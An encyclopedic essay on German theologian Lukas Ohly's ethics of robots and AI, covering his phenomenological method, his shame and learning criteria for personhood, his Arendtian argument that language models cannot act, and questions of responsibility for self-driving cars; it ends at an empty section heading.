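# Lukas Ohly's Protestant theological ethics of robots and artificial intelligence

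## Who Lukas Ohly is and how he argues

Lukas Ohly (born 1969) is a German Protestant theologian who writes on the ethics of robots, self-driving cars and language models such as those behind ChatGPT. He works as a pastor and teaches at Goethe University Frankfurt. His conclusions about machines are mostly negative: a robot is not a person, it cannot bear responsibility for what it does, and a language model makes no claim that its sentences are true. Many people with no interest in religion would agree, but Ohly's reasoning is unusual. He argues from phenomenology, the philosophical method of describing how things appear in experience before explaining their causes, and he holds that careful description of this kind reveals what makes people speak of God.

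### From bioethics to chatbots

Ohly already had a master's degree in philosophy when, in 2000, he took his doctorate in Frankfurt and became a pastor of the Protestant Church of Kurhessen-Waldeck, a regional church mostly in the state of Hesse. In 2007 he completed his habilitation, the further qualification that German universities traditionally expect of a professor, and became theological director of studies for the church district of Hanau. Since 2013 he has also been an *außerplanmäßiger Professor* in Frankfurt, a title without a chair that is roughly equivalent to adjunct professor. His curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf 2025*, lists all three posts as current (Ohly, 2025).

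Ohly worked on medical ethics before he turned to machines. He wrote his doctoral thesis on assisted dying and his habilitation thesis on germline therapy and reproductive cloning, and for years he taught bioethics more often than digital topics. The worry about how being designed by someone else affects a cloned person is close to the worry about robots. In the summer of 2013 he taught a seminar on ethics in cyberspace, and a year later one called "Living with robots, being steered by robots".

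The first book in which Ohly treats AI as a topic of its own is *Schöpfungstheologie und Schöpfungsethik im biotechnologischen Zeitalter* ("Theology and Ethics of Creation in the Biotechnological Age"), published seven years before ChatGPT (Ohly, 2015). He groups artificial intelligence with synthetic life as something new that human beings bring into the world. In one chapter he asks whether society can integrate artificial intelligence, and in another he discusses life with humanoid machines.

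In 2019 robotics and AI became central to Ohly's work. That summer he lectured on the ethical problems they raise and ran a seminar called "Persons, Animals, Computers" on the moral status of intelligent beings, meaning whether others owe them consideration for their own sake. He repeated the seminar in Cologne in 2020 and in Frankfurt in 2021. Also in 2019, he published *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Ethics of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence"), his main statement on robots and persons, and an article on whether a self-driving car can be the author of its decisions. In 2022 he published a second article on self-driving cars, about whom the car should let live, and in 2023 one on the limits of digital making, which draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt.

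ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By April 2023 Ohly was leading a project on AI text generators with Gerhard Schreiber, then at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Hermann-Josef Große Kracht. The project was based at ZEVEDI, a research network on responsible digitalisation in Hesse. According to ZEVEDI's *Discourses of disruptive digital technologies using the example of AI text generators*, the project held a conference in Darmstadt that August on how text generators change scholarly discourse, its funding ended in December, and a book followed in January. The book, Schreiber and Ohly (2024), *KI:Text*, has more than thirty chapters, on subjects including law, medicine and Latin lessons. The title of Ohly's own chapter, "Als was Texte erscheinen" ("As What Texts Appear"), puts the question in phenomenological terms.

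In 2024, Ohly also published *Ethik für ChatGPT*, a book on language models, and an English article in the journal *Filozofia* on whether such models can and should act politically. His latest text is a chapter on ChatGPT, the "death of the author" and the validity of texts in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Holischka, Kreisbeck and colleagues, 2026), a volume that grew out of a lecture series at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt.

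These writings on machines are a small part of Ohly's work. His curriculum vitae lists 23 monographs up to 2024, only two of which have AI or ChatGPT in the title. His listed current research interests include phenomenology, transhumanism, bioethics and religious conflict, but not artificial intelligence. So the writings on machines apply a way of thinking that he worked out elsewhere, mostly in books about God and creation, and some of their premises are hard to understand without it.

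### The body from within

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century. Its method is to temporarily set aside what causes an experience and whether its object exists, and to describe what the experience is like and what belongs to it. Someone listening to a melody, for example, hears a tune with a beginning and an expected end. Air pressure and nerve signals explain how hearing happens, but they are not part of what the listener hears, so a phenomenological description does not start with them.

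One application of this rule is easy in German, which has two words for the body. *Körper* is the body as a physical object, which a doctor can weigh and X-ray. *Leib*, usually translated as "lived body", is the body as felt from within. A dental X-ray can show a cavity in the *Körper* but not the ache, which belongs to the *Leib* and may seem to fill half the head.

Ohly has worked with the idea of the lived body (*Leib*) throughout his career. The subtitle of his habilitation thesis names it as a theme in the objections to cloning. In 2005 he wrote on church interiors, drawing on Hermann Schmitz, a German philosopher who built an entire system around the *Leib*, and in 2009 he tried to derive God's omniscience from it. For a writer with this background, a robot's arms and face show that it has a physical body (*Körper*), but not that it has a *Leib*.

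### What befalls us

The most important concept in Ohly's thought is *Widerfahrnis*, a slightly old-fashioned German word for something that happens to a person, or, in the nearest English, "what befalls us". Ohly uses it for the side of an experience that comes about without our doing, which he strictly distinguishes from the content of the experience, meaning what we see, hear or think. To justify the distinction in his 2026 chapter, he refers to a chapter on befalling and *Tatsächlichkeit* ("factuality") in his 2015 book on creation. He needed the concept because of the problem that book starts from. Ohly argued that if human beings can produce living things and intelligent machines, it no longer makes sense to treat creation and evolution as an either-or choice. The question is then how anything becomes real at all, which naming a divine or human maker only postpones.

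Ohly (2024) opens *Gottesphänomene* ("Phenomena of God"), his most recent book on the philosophy of religion, with an everyday example. He imagines the street lamp in front of his house on a winter day, with snow falling on it, and asks what about this image is beyond doubt. He can doubt that he has the image right now, since he might be thinking of the snowy lamp without picturing it, much as a weather sensor registers snow on the lamp without having an image of it. He grants that he cannot doubt the image while he is having it, but he calls this a tautology (if I have an image, I have one) that would hold just as well for a palm tree. He can still be certain that the image is what it is, even while he is not having it. This certainty does not come from anything in the image's content, whether lamp or snow.

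Ohly uses the lamp to introduce *Tatsächlichkeit*, the fact that a thing is what it is, rather than the related concept of *Widerfahrnis*, or befalling. *Tatsächlichkeit* holds of everything, including lamps that no one looks at, whereas befalling needs somebody whom it befalls. But both are distinct from content in the same way, so the example is easy to adapt. If a man goes to the window and sees the lamp in the snow, the lamp, the snow and the yellow light are the content, which he can describe, photograph or ask a meteorologist about. The fact that the sight comes to him is separate from that content. He chose to go to the window but not to be struck by what he saw, and "it struck me" would never be an item on his list of things in the scene, however long he made it.

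Ohly's reason for treating only this second side as theological comes partly from Husserl, who excluded God from the phenomenological method. As Ohly reads him, Husserl excluded God as an object of thought, one more thing whose existence the phenomenologist leaves open. Ohly does not try to restore that object. He follows Husserl's student Martin Heidegger, who distinguished between the things that are and their being, and concludes that one can speak of God's reality without assuming, let alone proving, that God exists as some thing. On this view, God is not among the contents of experience, so theology does not contradict the meteorologist. The happening itself requires religious language. Ohly considers *Tatsächlichkeit* religious because it appears in every phenomenon, because neither objects nor logic account for it (logic, too, is what it is), and because it holds unconditionally, since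 any condition placed on it would already have to be what it is.

Ohly himself reports a standard objection to this kind of move. The French philosopher Dominique Janicaud charged Heidegger and his successors with smuggling metaphysics into phenomenology by finding in the phenomena what they had first put there. Ohly answers that whatever forms in experience really does form, even when it is only an illusion, so reality consists of more than objects. This is a good answer as far as it goes, since an illusion of water on a hot road really occurs even though there is no water. But it does not yet show that "God" is the right name for the occurring, and a secular philosopher could grant Ohly every step up to that point and then stop. Ohly is aware of the suspicion, and in one of the book's section headings he asks whether he is offering phenomenological evidence or a trick.

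Ohly uses the distinction to criticise other theologians. *Faktizität als theologische Kategorie* (Ohly, 2018) examines the work of Eilert Herms, who separates the fact that something is given to us to understand from what is given. Herms was extending an idea of Friedrich Schleiermacher, the nineteenth-century theologian who traced religion to a feeling of absolute dependence. Ohly calls the separation an important discovery but objects that Herms attaches too much doctrine to it. In a 2015 article, *Die zeitliche Paradoxie des Ereignisses bei Karl Barth*, he more boldly reinterprets Barth, for whom people know God only where God reveals himself. Ohly argues there that every event has a moment of befalling, which first gives time its direction rather than occurring at a point in time. He thus turns Barth's account of revelation, which Barth meant to describe something exclusive, into a framework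 for events in general, including a snowfall.

### Can a reader leave the theology out?

Ohly's method finds the same structure in revelation and in a street lamp, which raises the question of what the religious vocabulary adds. He addresses this in the methodological note that closes the 2026 chapter. In the chapter he argues that people who read a text cannot help encountering it as something that may be valid, whoever or whatever produced it. He notes that he has made this argument without any explicit theology, but says the theology is implied. He distinguishes the demand to take the text as claiming something, which befalls readers, from the content of the claim, which they have to work out for themselves. He writes that he has shown elsewhere that people speak of God because events have this character of befalling them. But he concedes that whether one looks for a theological description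 of the distinction makes no difference to the chapter's claim.

So an atheist can accept or reject what Ohly says about ChatGPT on the same grounds as a believer. This concession fits his position that God is not an additional object. If he is right, believer and atheist are considering the same feature of experience, and the believer has no private evidence.

Ohly sounds less relaxed in *Gottesphänomene*. He allows that one can try to avoid a religious reading of *Tatsächlichkeit*, but he warns against two ways of doing it. The first attributes the phenomenon to brain processes. Ohly calls this a category mistake, because brain processes are themselves something that is what it is, so they cannot explain why anything is. The second grants that we have to think this way but attributes that to how our minds evolved. He argues that this fails because it imagines a situation beyond our thinking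 in which things would not be what they are, and even that situation would have to be what it is. Both replies have force against someone who wants to explain the phenomenon away, but not against a reader who accepts it and declines to call it divine, a position the 2026 note allows.

The publisher's summary of *Gottesphänomene* goes further. According to it, the principle "everything is what it is" is accessible only in faith. Taken at face value, this conflicts with the note, since an unbeliever could then hardly follow the argument. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish noticing a fact from relating to it. Anyone can notice that a sight or a sentence befalls them, but trusting what befalls them, or giving thanks for it, is an act of faith. Ohly does not make this distinction in the note, and a one-paragraph summary is little evidence of what he would say.

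The texts support the view that Ohly's claim about texts can be true without theology, but that theology contributes to what he recommends. In the same chapter, he gives the churches a task of their own, noting that they already live by interpreting texts together and pay attention to how validity befalls people. Ohly bases his talk of God on the experience of being befallen, and not the other way round, so the theology won't help a reader who doubts that experience or doubts that we can learn anything about machines from it.

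## Why robots are not persons

In *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), Ohly works out what a robot is from a moral point of view. The book is about 155 pages long, excluding the bibliography, and appeared in a series he has managed since 2016.

According to the publisher's description of *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, public debate about digitalisation swings between fantasies of salvation and visions of catastrophe, while theological ethics is still finding its approach. Ohly wants to lay a foundation for applied ethics. Deciding whether a care robot may comfort a dying patient, for instance, first requires knowing whether the robot is a someone or a something, so the book focuses mainly on the moral status of robots and AI. Tretter (2026), in *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten*, a review of German theological books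 on AI, likewise lists it among the works that supply concepts and norms for studies of particular uses.

Ohly holds that essential features of meeting another person do not occur with robots. According to the description, we cannot remain ashamed before a robot, and we cannot attribute its ability to learn to a being that learns. The description presents these as theological criteria of human status, which nobody can replicate. It states these conclusions without their premises, so the steps below are a reconstruction based on Ohly's other work and the philosophers he discusses.

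### Shame before a machine

Ohly published articles on Jean-Paul Sartre in 2005 and 2006, and Sartre is the obvious source for an argument from shame. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre imagines a man looking through a keyhole, absorbed in what he sees. He hears footsteps in the corridor and is suddenly ashamed. In being ashamed, he already experiences himself as seen by someone, without first inferring that the footsteps belong to a conscious being and that shame is therefore appropriate.

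With this in hand, the argument might run as follows:

1. When I am ashamed before someone, I experience another who sees and judges me, and I do not choose this experience.
2. If someone really is there, my shame can persist once I know who or what is facing me.
3. My shame before a robot does not persist. I may flinch when its head turns towards me, but the feeling fades when I remember that it is a machine.
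4. So a robot does not confront me as another person does.
5. A being that cannot confront anyone in this way does not have the status of a person.

The first three steps describe experience, the fourth interprets it, and the fifth draws the conclusion about status. The word "remain" (in German, *anhaltend*, "lastingly") is important because it allows Ohly to admit that people do blush in front of robots. It also helps with cases where the shame lasts but has a different object. Someone who undresses in front of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera may worry for weeks about who has seen the footage, but they are ashamed before the company's employees, not the vacuum cleaner. In a similar case from Sartre, the man at the keyhole turns round and finds the corridor empty. He may stay uneasy and stop spying, but he is not ashamed before the corridor.

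The lived body, meaning the body as felt from within, plausibly enters the argument here, though the publisher's description does not mention it. Shame is a bodily feeling, with a hot face and a wish to sink into the floor, and it exposes more than a physical object. A camera records the physical body, but I can be exposed only before someone who also lives in a body and knows what exposure is.

Some experimental evidence supports the everyday observation. *Robots do not judge* (Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn, 2023) reports five laboratory, field and online studies of embarrassing encounters, such as getting medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. Customers felt less judged by a service robot than by a human employee, and they preferred the robot for embarrassing purchases. But they felt more judged when the robot looked more human. This second result is awkward for Ohly because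 it means designers can increase at least the beginnings of that feeling. He could reply that such brief encounters show how embarrassment starts, not whether it lasts. A better test would be to ask the same people weeks later whether they were still ashamed, and before whom.

A more serious difficulty is that shame may reflect our beliefs about someone's status instead of revealing that status. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the sociologist Norbert Elias retells a story about the Marquise du Châtelet, an eighteenth-century French aristocrat, who bathed naked in front of a manservant and scolded him for pouring the hot water badly. He was mortified, but she felt no shame. This was a fact about her and her society, and it made him no less a person. Ohly can answer that his criterion concerns what we *can* feel, and the marquise could have learned to feel ashamed before her servant. This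 is a fair answer, but it requires him to show that people could not feel lasting shame before robots, not just that they don't.

### Learning without a learner

In his other criterion, Ohly grants that robots learn, in the sense that their performance improves with training, but he denies that there is a being to whom the learning belongs. The German verb for this attribution is *zurechnen*, to credit or impute, which German speakers also use for guilt.

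When a girl learns to ride a bicycle, the same person who wobbled and fell can later ride. The skill belongs to her lived body, since she could not say which muscles she uses to keep her balance. She may be proud of it, and her parents can praise her. A walking robot often acquires its skill differently. Engineers simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once, use their falls to adjust the numbers in a single neural network, and load that network into every machine they ship. A new robot can therefore walk on its first day without ever having fallen. Learning has taken place, but it is hard to identify a learner, because it would be odd to say that the new robot learned to walk, and just as odd to say it of the simulated copies, which the engineers have long since deleted.

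This bears on the moral status of robots. If a robot's training does not belong to anyone's life, it does not make the robot itself better or worse off. An engineer who trains a robot badly may wrong its owner or the people it bumps into, but not the robot, whereas a teacher who neglects a pupil wrongs the pupil.

The example is persuasive partly because of how companies currently train robots. An engineer could build a robot that learns only from its own physical falls, with a network that nobody copies. This robot would have a continuous history, and "it learned to walk" would sound natural. To deny that it is a learner, Ohly would have to say that the falls were not falls *for* the robot, because it felt nothing. The argument would then rest on the robot's lack of a lived body, and the way we attribute learning would add nothing to it.

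The neurological patient Henry Molaison raises a related problem. After brain surgery he could form almost no new conscious memories, yet over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. We readily say that Molaison learned to do it, but we say so because we already take him to be someone, not because his improvement looked different from a machine's. So the learning criterion seems to presuppose the personhood it is supposed to show. Ohly may not mind, since as a phenomenologist he wants to describe how persons appear to us, not to prove from neutral premises that they exist. But someone who seriously wonders whether a robot is a person will want more than such a description.

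### What an engineer cannot add

Ohly's view that nobody can rebuild these features makes most sense in light of his distinction between the content of an experience and the fact that it befalls us. An engineer can add content to a robot, such as warmer skin, a better memory for names or a blush, and an observer could list each addition. The fact that another person confronts me does not belong on that list, so no component could supply it. If this reading is right, the argument does not depend on how good robots were in 2019, and their progress since then does not refute it.

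But the fact that no one can build this feature does not show that it cannot occur in something people have built. Neither parents nor an embryologist who performs in vitro fertilisation can manufacture the way in which a child confronts its parents as someone else. They bring about certain physical conditions, and then someone is there. Ohly himself counts artificial intelligence as new life that human beings create, so on his own view an artefact might one day confront us as a person does, without any engineer having designed that feature. To rule this out, he has to rely on the observation that it does not happen, which may not remain true.

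### Infants, animals and a convincing humanoid

The shame criterion concerns the one before whom we are ashamed. It does not require persons to be able to feel shame themselves, a requirement that newborns and some adults would fail. We can be ashamed before a man who has never felt shame, for example if we have cheated him.

Newborns are a less clear case. A father who has screamed at his crying baby may be ashamed for days, but a sceptic could say that he is ashamed before the baby's mother, or before the adult the baby will become. The learning criterion helps, because babies learn from their first days and nobody doubts who is learning. A patient in an irreversible coma is the reverse. She no longer learns, but her daughter can be ashamed at her bedside for not having come sooner. Such shame may even outlast her death, and one of Ohly's articles on Sartre is about encountering the dead.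 If persons had to satisfy both criteria, the coma patient would not count as a person. It is more charitable to read the criteria as two ways in which someone's presence shows itself, either of which would be enough.

On that reading, however, many animals qualify. When a dog works out how to open the fridge, the dog itself has learned. Shame before animals is also possible. The philosopher Jacques Derrida describes in *The Animal That Therefore I Am* how he felt ashamed when his cat saw him naked. Since Ohly's criteria are supposed to pick out *human* status, he must either grant that status to some animals or add a criterion that excludes them. His seminar on persons, animals and computers suggests that he has thought about the problem.

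Animals also show that a being can matter morally without being a person. Klinge (2025), in *Maschine*, an article in an online encyclopedia of theology, uses this point to reach a milder conclusion about robots. Like Ohly, he doubts that machines can make real ethical decisions and prefers to see them as aids. But he thinks that moral agency comes in degrees, that even beings without it can have rights, and that highly intelligent machines could therefore have a limited legal status. Neither the shame criterion nor the learning criterion rules this out, unless Ohly adds that personal status is the only kind that counts. Ohly's 2018 article, to judge by its title, argues for a *kategorial* use of the concept of status. This suggests that he thinks status marks what kind of being something is, which would leave less room for degrees.

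The hardest case is a humanoid that people take for a person. Heil, Wadephul and Wendland (2019), in *Robotik und die Zuschreibung von Bewusstsein*, recall that in 2018 the German chancellor exchanged pleasantries and discussed football results on stage with Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. They judge that the staging worked, but everyone in the room knew that Sophia was a robot. Suppose instead that I once lied to a colleague of five years, have been ashamed of it ever since, and now learn that she is a robot. Ohly has to predict that my shame before her will fade. If it does not, she seems to have the status of a person by his own criterion. He could say that my continuing shame is a mistake, but then whether it is a mistake depends on some other fact about her, most likely whether she has a lived body, and shame is only a fallible sign of that fact.

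### Dignity and the image of God

Ohly's two criteria for personhood concern what happens when we meet someone. They don't depend on the statement in Genesis that God made human beings in his image. Readers will probably expect a Protestant theologian to argue from that statement that robots lack the dignity that comes with the image, because human beings, not God, made them. Neither the description of Ohly's 2019 book nor the published review of his later handbook attributes this argument to him, although he knows the theme, having reviewed a book on the image of God by the theologian Michael Welker in 2022.

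Human dignity has been one of Ohly's topics since his doctoral thesis on assisted dying, whose subtitle includes the term. He returned to it in the handbook *Ethische Begriffe in biblischer Perspektive*, which outlines the current debate about each of thirty ethical terms and then interprets a biblical passage. Human dignity is one of these terms, and another entry covers both robotics and genetic engineering.

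The handbook's method also makes a simple appeal to Genesis unlikely. According to Jekel's (2023) review of *Ethische Begriffe in biblischer Perspektive*, Ohly looks in the Bible for obligations that survive ethical scrutiny rather than deriving ethics from biblical commands, and he focuses on interpretations of God and human beings. Jekel, a New Testament scholar, finds the readings lively but regrets that Ohly does not draw on specialist biblical scholarship.

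Ohly's reading of the Exodus story, as Jekel describes it, is about freedom but also bears on robots. A pillar of cloud and fire leads the Israelites through the desert. Ohly takes this to mean that human beings are not free by nature and that someone has to prompt them to become free. God does so by tearing them out of secure habits into situations they did not foresee. Jekel objects that people who can choose only between slavery, death in the desert and walking on are not very free. The reading resembles the argument about robots, because Ohly treats freedom as the result of something that happens to us, not as a feature that humans have and machines lack. If he thinks of dignity in the same way, acquiring more human abilities would not help a robot, but this is an inference from the passage on freedom and not something he is on record as saying.

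### Does status depend on how we treat robots?

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, reject the usual way of settling moral status, which is to name a property such as consciousness and check who has it. People disagree about which property matters, and nobody can look inside another mind to check. Coeckelbergh, in *Robot rights?* (2010), proposes that moral consideration depends on social relations and on how a being appears to us within them. Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), draws on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the face of another person makes a demand on me before I know what kind of being it is. On this view, moral status depends on how we encounter and treat a being, so a robot could acquire it.

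Gunkel's historical argument gives the view some support. Sombetzki reports Gunkel's claim that the question of the machine is the other side of the question of the animal. Descartes put animals and machines in the same category, and philosophers gave up this equation only in the twentieth century, to the benefit of animals. People have been wrong before when they were sure that nobody was there, and those who confidently report that robots do not confront us could be making the same mistake.

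Ohly is closer to the relational view than his conclusion suggests. He too starts from the encounter rather than a list of properties, and one of his articles on Sartre is also about Levinas. He could reply that the relational view confuses what we do with what happens to us. I can decide to greet a robot, name it and thank it for its help, but I cannot decide to be ashamed before it next week. If treatment were enough, we could give status to anything by treating it well, and an abandoned child whom everyone ignored would have none. We cannot confer status at will through lasting shame, because it comes whether we want it or not.

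Siegemund's explanation in *Ein Bild, das uns gleich sei* (2021) would help Ohly here. The title applies to robots God's words in Genesis about making human beings in his likeness. Siegemund argues that we picture robots as human-like because we need somewhere to store standards and instructions that we have placed beyond our own control. If he is right, we encounter a set of our own rules in the robot, and the impression of another person comes from us.

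Other theologians show that one can understand persons through their relations without counting robots as persons. Tretter describes a study by Alexandra Kaiser-Duliba, who applies the philosopher Paul Ricœur's relational concept of the person to nursing. She finds that robots can help fit care to individual needs when nurses are scarce but can also crowd out empathy and human contact, and she concludes that many such systems should not be used. The relations that matter to her are the patient's, which a robot can serve or damage.

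Gunkel would not accept that he has confused doing with undergoing, since Levinas also holds that I do not choose the demand the other makes on me. Both sides therefore accept that a being can confront us before we have classified it. They disagree about whether a robot could be such a being, which Ohly denies and Gunkel leaves open. To defend his stronger claim, Ohly needs either evidence that shame before robots always fades or an argument that a being without a lived body cannot confront anyone, and the two criteria alone provide neither.

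## Whether machines can act and who is responsible

Self-driving cars raise the question of responsibility even for readers who have always believed that robots are not persons. These cars brake, change lanes and occasionally hit someone, and when a human driver does these things, we expect the driver to answer for them.

### The author of a swerve

Ohly (2019), *Was heißt hier autonom?*, addresses this question in a seven-page journal article. The title means roughly "What do you mean, autonomous?", and German speakers usually use "Was heißt hier" to object to a word someone has just used. The subtitle adds the term moral authorship (*moralische Autorenschaft*). A moral author is the one to whom we rightly attribute a decision and its consequences. The title makes Ohly's doubt plain, but the reasoning below is reconstructed from his later work and the surrounding debate.

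Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without human help. Since Kant, philosophers have usually called a being autonomous only if it gives itself the law it follows, and so can ask whether that law is a good one. The theologian Nicole Kunkel uses this difference to criticise the phrase "autonomous weapons". According to *Der Tragödie erster Teil?*, Kutz's (2024) review of a volume on theology and AI, she objects that the phrase suggests machines that set their own goals, although developers have fixed those goals in advance, and she prefers "autoregulative". Her point also applies to cars. Developers do not write down every manoeuvre of a car that learns from data, but they choose what it learns to achieve, and the car cannot reconsider their choice.

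On this reading, a car can make a decision without being its author. Ohly (2024) similarly says in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* that AI in general can make decisions but cannot act, and that it is an instrument of production. We normally attribute what an instrument does to the people who make or use it, but this does not settle which person is the author of a particular swerve. In the same paper, Ohly also worries that cars and care robots that can decide will compete with the autonomy of society's members.

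*Autonomes Fahren* (Steenblock, 2025), a theology thesis by an engineer who works on driver assistance, gives the car a larger role. On the car industry's scale of automation, the person in the driver's seat is not driving while a "level 3" system is switched on. Steenblock infers from this that the car takes over responsibility for what it does. This does not follow, because even if the person in the seat is no longer responsible, responsibility could just as well have passed to the manufacturer as to the car.

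Ohly's 2022 chapter "Whom should the self-driving car let live?: Digital Transformations of Ethics" takes its question from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a tram so that it kills one person instead of several. With cars, the choice might be between a child and a pensioner. A German government commission proposed rules for such cases in 2017. It prohibited software that selects victims by age, sex or physical condition, as well as offsetting victims against one another, but it accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general might be defensible.

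Ohly's later distinction between acting and producing suggests a different objection, about when and where someone makes the choice. A driver who swerves has perhaps a second to decide, and others can blame or forgive her afterwards. A programmer who ranks possible victims has months, will never meet any of them, and makes the moral choice for every car the company sells, as part of the product's specification. Legislators do much the same when they raise a speed limit knowing that more people will die, but they argue in public and voters can remove them. If this is Ohly's objection, he can accept rules made in advance as long as a parliament makes them, but he should be suspicious of even a fair rule if a company writes it into its code on its own authority.

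### Making and acting

Ohly takes the distinction between making and acting from Hannah Arendt, who draws it in *The Human Condition* (1958). A carpenter who makes a table starts with a plan, and the job is over when the table matches it. Someone who acts begins something new among other people, whose responses she cannot control. When workers go on strike, for example, nobody can know at the outset how it will end or undo it afterwards. Arendt thinks of action as political and ties it to freedom and speech.

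She also says that people act without the mediation of material things. Ohly raises the objections that speakers need sound waves and that a parliament that redistributes tax money affects people's material lives. He answers that acting and making are different categories that can apply to the same situation. Members of parliament act when they vote on how to distribute the money, even though they need ballot papers. When an official calculates what each citizen owes, this counts as making. Similarly, a self-service till and a human cashier can process the same payment, but the customer and the cashier also recognise each other as free persons, which has nothing to do with the payment.

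### Creation and the limits of digital making

Ohly's 2023 chapter, "Digital Transformation of the Invisible", connects this distinction with the theology of creation. A maker needs material and a plan, whereas God, in the traditional doctrine, creates out of nothing. In the 2024 article, Ohly notes that Arendt transfers this divine ability to human beings, but with the restriction that they always begin something new among people who have already done so. A digital system, by contrast, works on data according to a program, so even its surprising output is made, as a carpenter's table is.

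The "invisible" in the title probably also comes from Arendt. One section of the chapter is about the hiddenness of the good, a theme she develops from Jesus's advice not to let the left hand know what the right hand is doing. She argues that a good deed stops being purely good once the doer displays it. If Ohly follows her here, digital making has another limit, because a computer can only process what someone has recorded, and an app that recorded its users' good deeds to count them would stop those deeds from being purely good.

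Kutz describes a more practical argument in the chapter. Ohly, following Arendt, holds that deciding takes priority over thinking in the digital revolution. His example is the digital Lord's Supper, in which Christians celebrate communion online. He warns that the argument becomes circular when a decision is supposed to produce its own justification. If a church decides that communion by video is valid and merely points to that decision when members ask why, it has given them no reason.

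This is a fair warning, but the circle is not specific to digital technology, since a synod could make the same mistake about grape juice. Kutz does not assess Ohly's chapter, but he complains that the volume is not always clear about what its contributors mean by AI and big data, and he would like to hear from an engineer next time. His complaint is relevant to Ohly because a video link and a neural network have very different limits. The link only transmits what people do, and people still make the decision about communion.

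### Can a language model act?

In the 2024 article, Ohly argues that machines cannot act. He says that to act is to form opinions with others, to begin something new and to show oneself to be different from them, and that a language model does none of this.

Ohly takes ChatGPT's habit of summarising both sides as evidence that it cannot share an opinion. This evidence is weak, since companies train their models to be even-handed on contested topics and could train them to take sides. Ohly anticipates this objection by mentioning Delphi, a model that gives definite moral verdicts. He says it reaches them by calculation, not negotiation. His argument therefore does not really depend on ChatGPT's indecision.

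Ohly denies that a model can begin anything new because its output is an immediate effect of its training data and its program. But he has just explained why material causes do not exclude action. A speaker's words depend on her mouth and brain, yet she still acts, because causes and actions belong to different categories of description. If people can act when their speech has material causes, then having such causes does not by itself show that a model does not act, and Ohly needs some further difference between humans and models.

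He finds it in individuality. A person is an individual before she adapts to her surroundings. A child distinguishes herself from others from the start, and only because of this can she adapt in her own way. A language model, by contrast, acquires a profile only through use. The same model serves many people at once and develops a different profile with each, so that, as Ohly puts it, the model differs from itself and not from others. Letting models talk to each other does not change this, since the process is the same whether a model exchanges text with a copy of itself or with another model.

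This draws on Arendt's distinction between *who* someone is and *what* someone is. A woman's qualities are what she is, and another woman might share them all. Ohly adds that who she is befalls her and us (his concept of *Widerfahrnis*), whereas a model's profile consists entirely of properties one could list.

The argument about copies is the strongest part of the case, but it depends on how companies deploy their models. It would not apply to a single system with its own body and memory, like the robot that learns only from its own falls. Ohly would have to say that such a system's individuality was still caused, and that real individuality never is. He calls this a logical point about persons, not a psychological one, but someone who thinks that a child's genes and upbringing cause her individuality will not accept it as logic.

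### Should it?

Ohly concludes that AI cannot act and therefore should not occupy the human sphere of action. This advice is for people, who can replace action with production even though a machine cannot act. If it were addressed to machines, the "therefore" would be odd, since there is no need to forbid what they cannot do.

Ohly has two objections to a government abolishing elections because an AI predicts the will of the citizens better than they can themselves. The first is that the government can justify the system only by its past accuracy. This is a good argument for a machine, but it is circular here because the AI ends up certifying itself. The second is that even a perfect prediction would destroy freedom. If the AI correctly predicts that a voter will regret their vote in eight months, and for that reason does not let them cast it, the voter is no longer free. Ohly sees politics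 as something people do together, not a search for the most efficient solution, so he thinks citizens have to accept the risk of being dissatisfied with the government they chose.

Ohly sees similar dangers in courts and public offices. If an office uses ChatGPT to reject an application and again to process the appeal, the applicant never reaches a person she could argue with.

These objections work better against replacing citizens with machines than against using machines to advise them, because a voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure still casts her own vote. Ohly recommends using communication technology sparingly when people cannot tell whether there is a person at the other end, though he does not reject digital news. He judges all digital debate by comparison with meeting face to face. This standard is demanding. Even the American revolutionaries, whom Arendt admired,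 did much of their arguing in pamphlets, often under false names.

*Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language* (2024) also draws on Arendt but recommends less withdrawal from the technology than Ohly does. Its concern is political de-skilling, meaning that people who rely on language models may lose the ability to engage critically and act together. As a remedy, it proposes *parrhesia*, the ancient practice of frank speech, through which citizens can form themselves politically in relation to the models. This seems more realistic than Ohly's advice, since avoiding a technology does little for people who have to use it at work.

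### Companies answer too

In his 2026 chapter in the volume edited by Holischka and colleagues, Ohly denies that an AI can bear any responsibility. He argues that it has no personal identity, so nobody can hold it responsible for its texts, and that it neither means nor stands behind what it expresses. The 2024 article helps explain the point about identity. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, it is unclear whether we should blame that one conversation, the user's profile or the model that is talking to thousands of other people at the same time.

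But companies are not persons in Ohly's sense either, since they have no lived body and nobody could be ashamed before them, and we routinely hold them responsible. Volkswagen built software into its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Steenblock uses the affair to show how hard it is to hold senior managers to account. It was easier to convict the company, which pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017.

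Ohly could answer that a company's responsibility comes from its people, since its directors can explain a decision, apologise for it and resign over it. This answer works for Volkswagen, where people chose to cheat, but less well where the company's decision is not the decision of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). For example, three directors might be willing to launch a car only if both its brakes and its sensors are safe. Anna trusts both, Ben trusts only the brakes, and Carla trusts only the sensors. If they vote on each part separately, both parts pass by two to one, and the company launches a car that two of its three directors consider unsafe. Still, each director accepted this way of voting and can answer for that.

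If responsibility includes liability, a machine can be responsible without being a person. German distinguishes liability (*Haftung*) from responsibility (*Verantwortung*, which contains the word for "answer"). Under German law, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong, so a victim can receive compensation without anyone establishing who was morally responsible. A parliament could make the car itself liable by giving it insurance and the status of an "electronic person", an idea the European Parliament raised in 2017. Ohly's argument does not show that this is impossible, but it suggests why it would be unsatisfying. An electronic person would have money but, unlike a company, no directors or anyone else who could explain or apologise.

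### The construction closure

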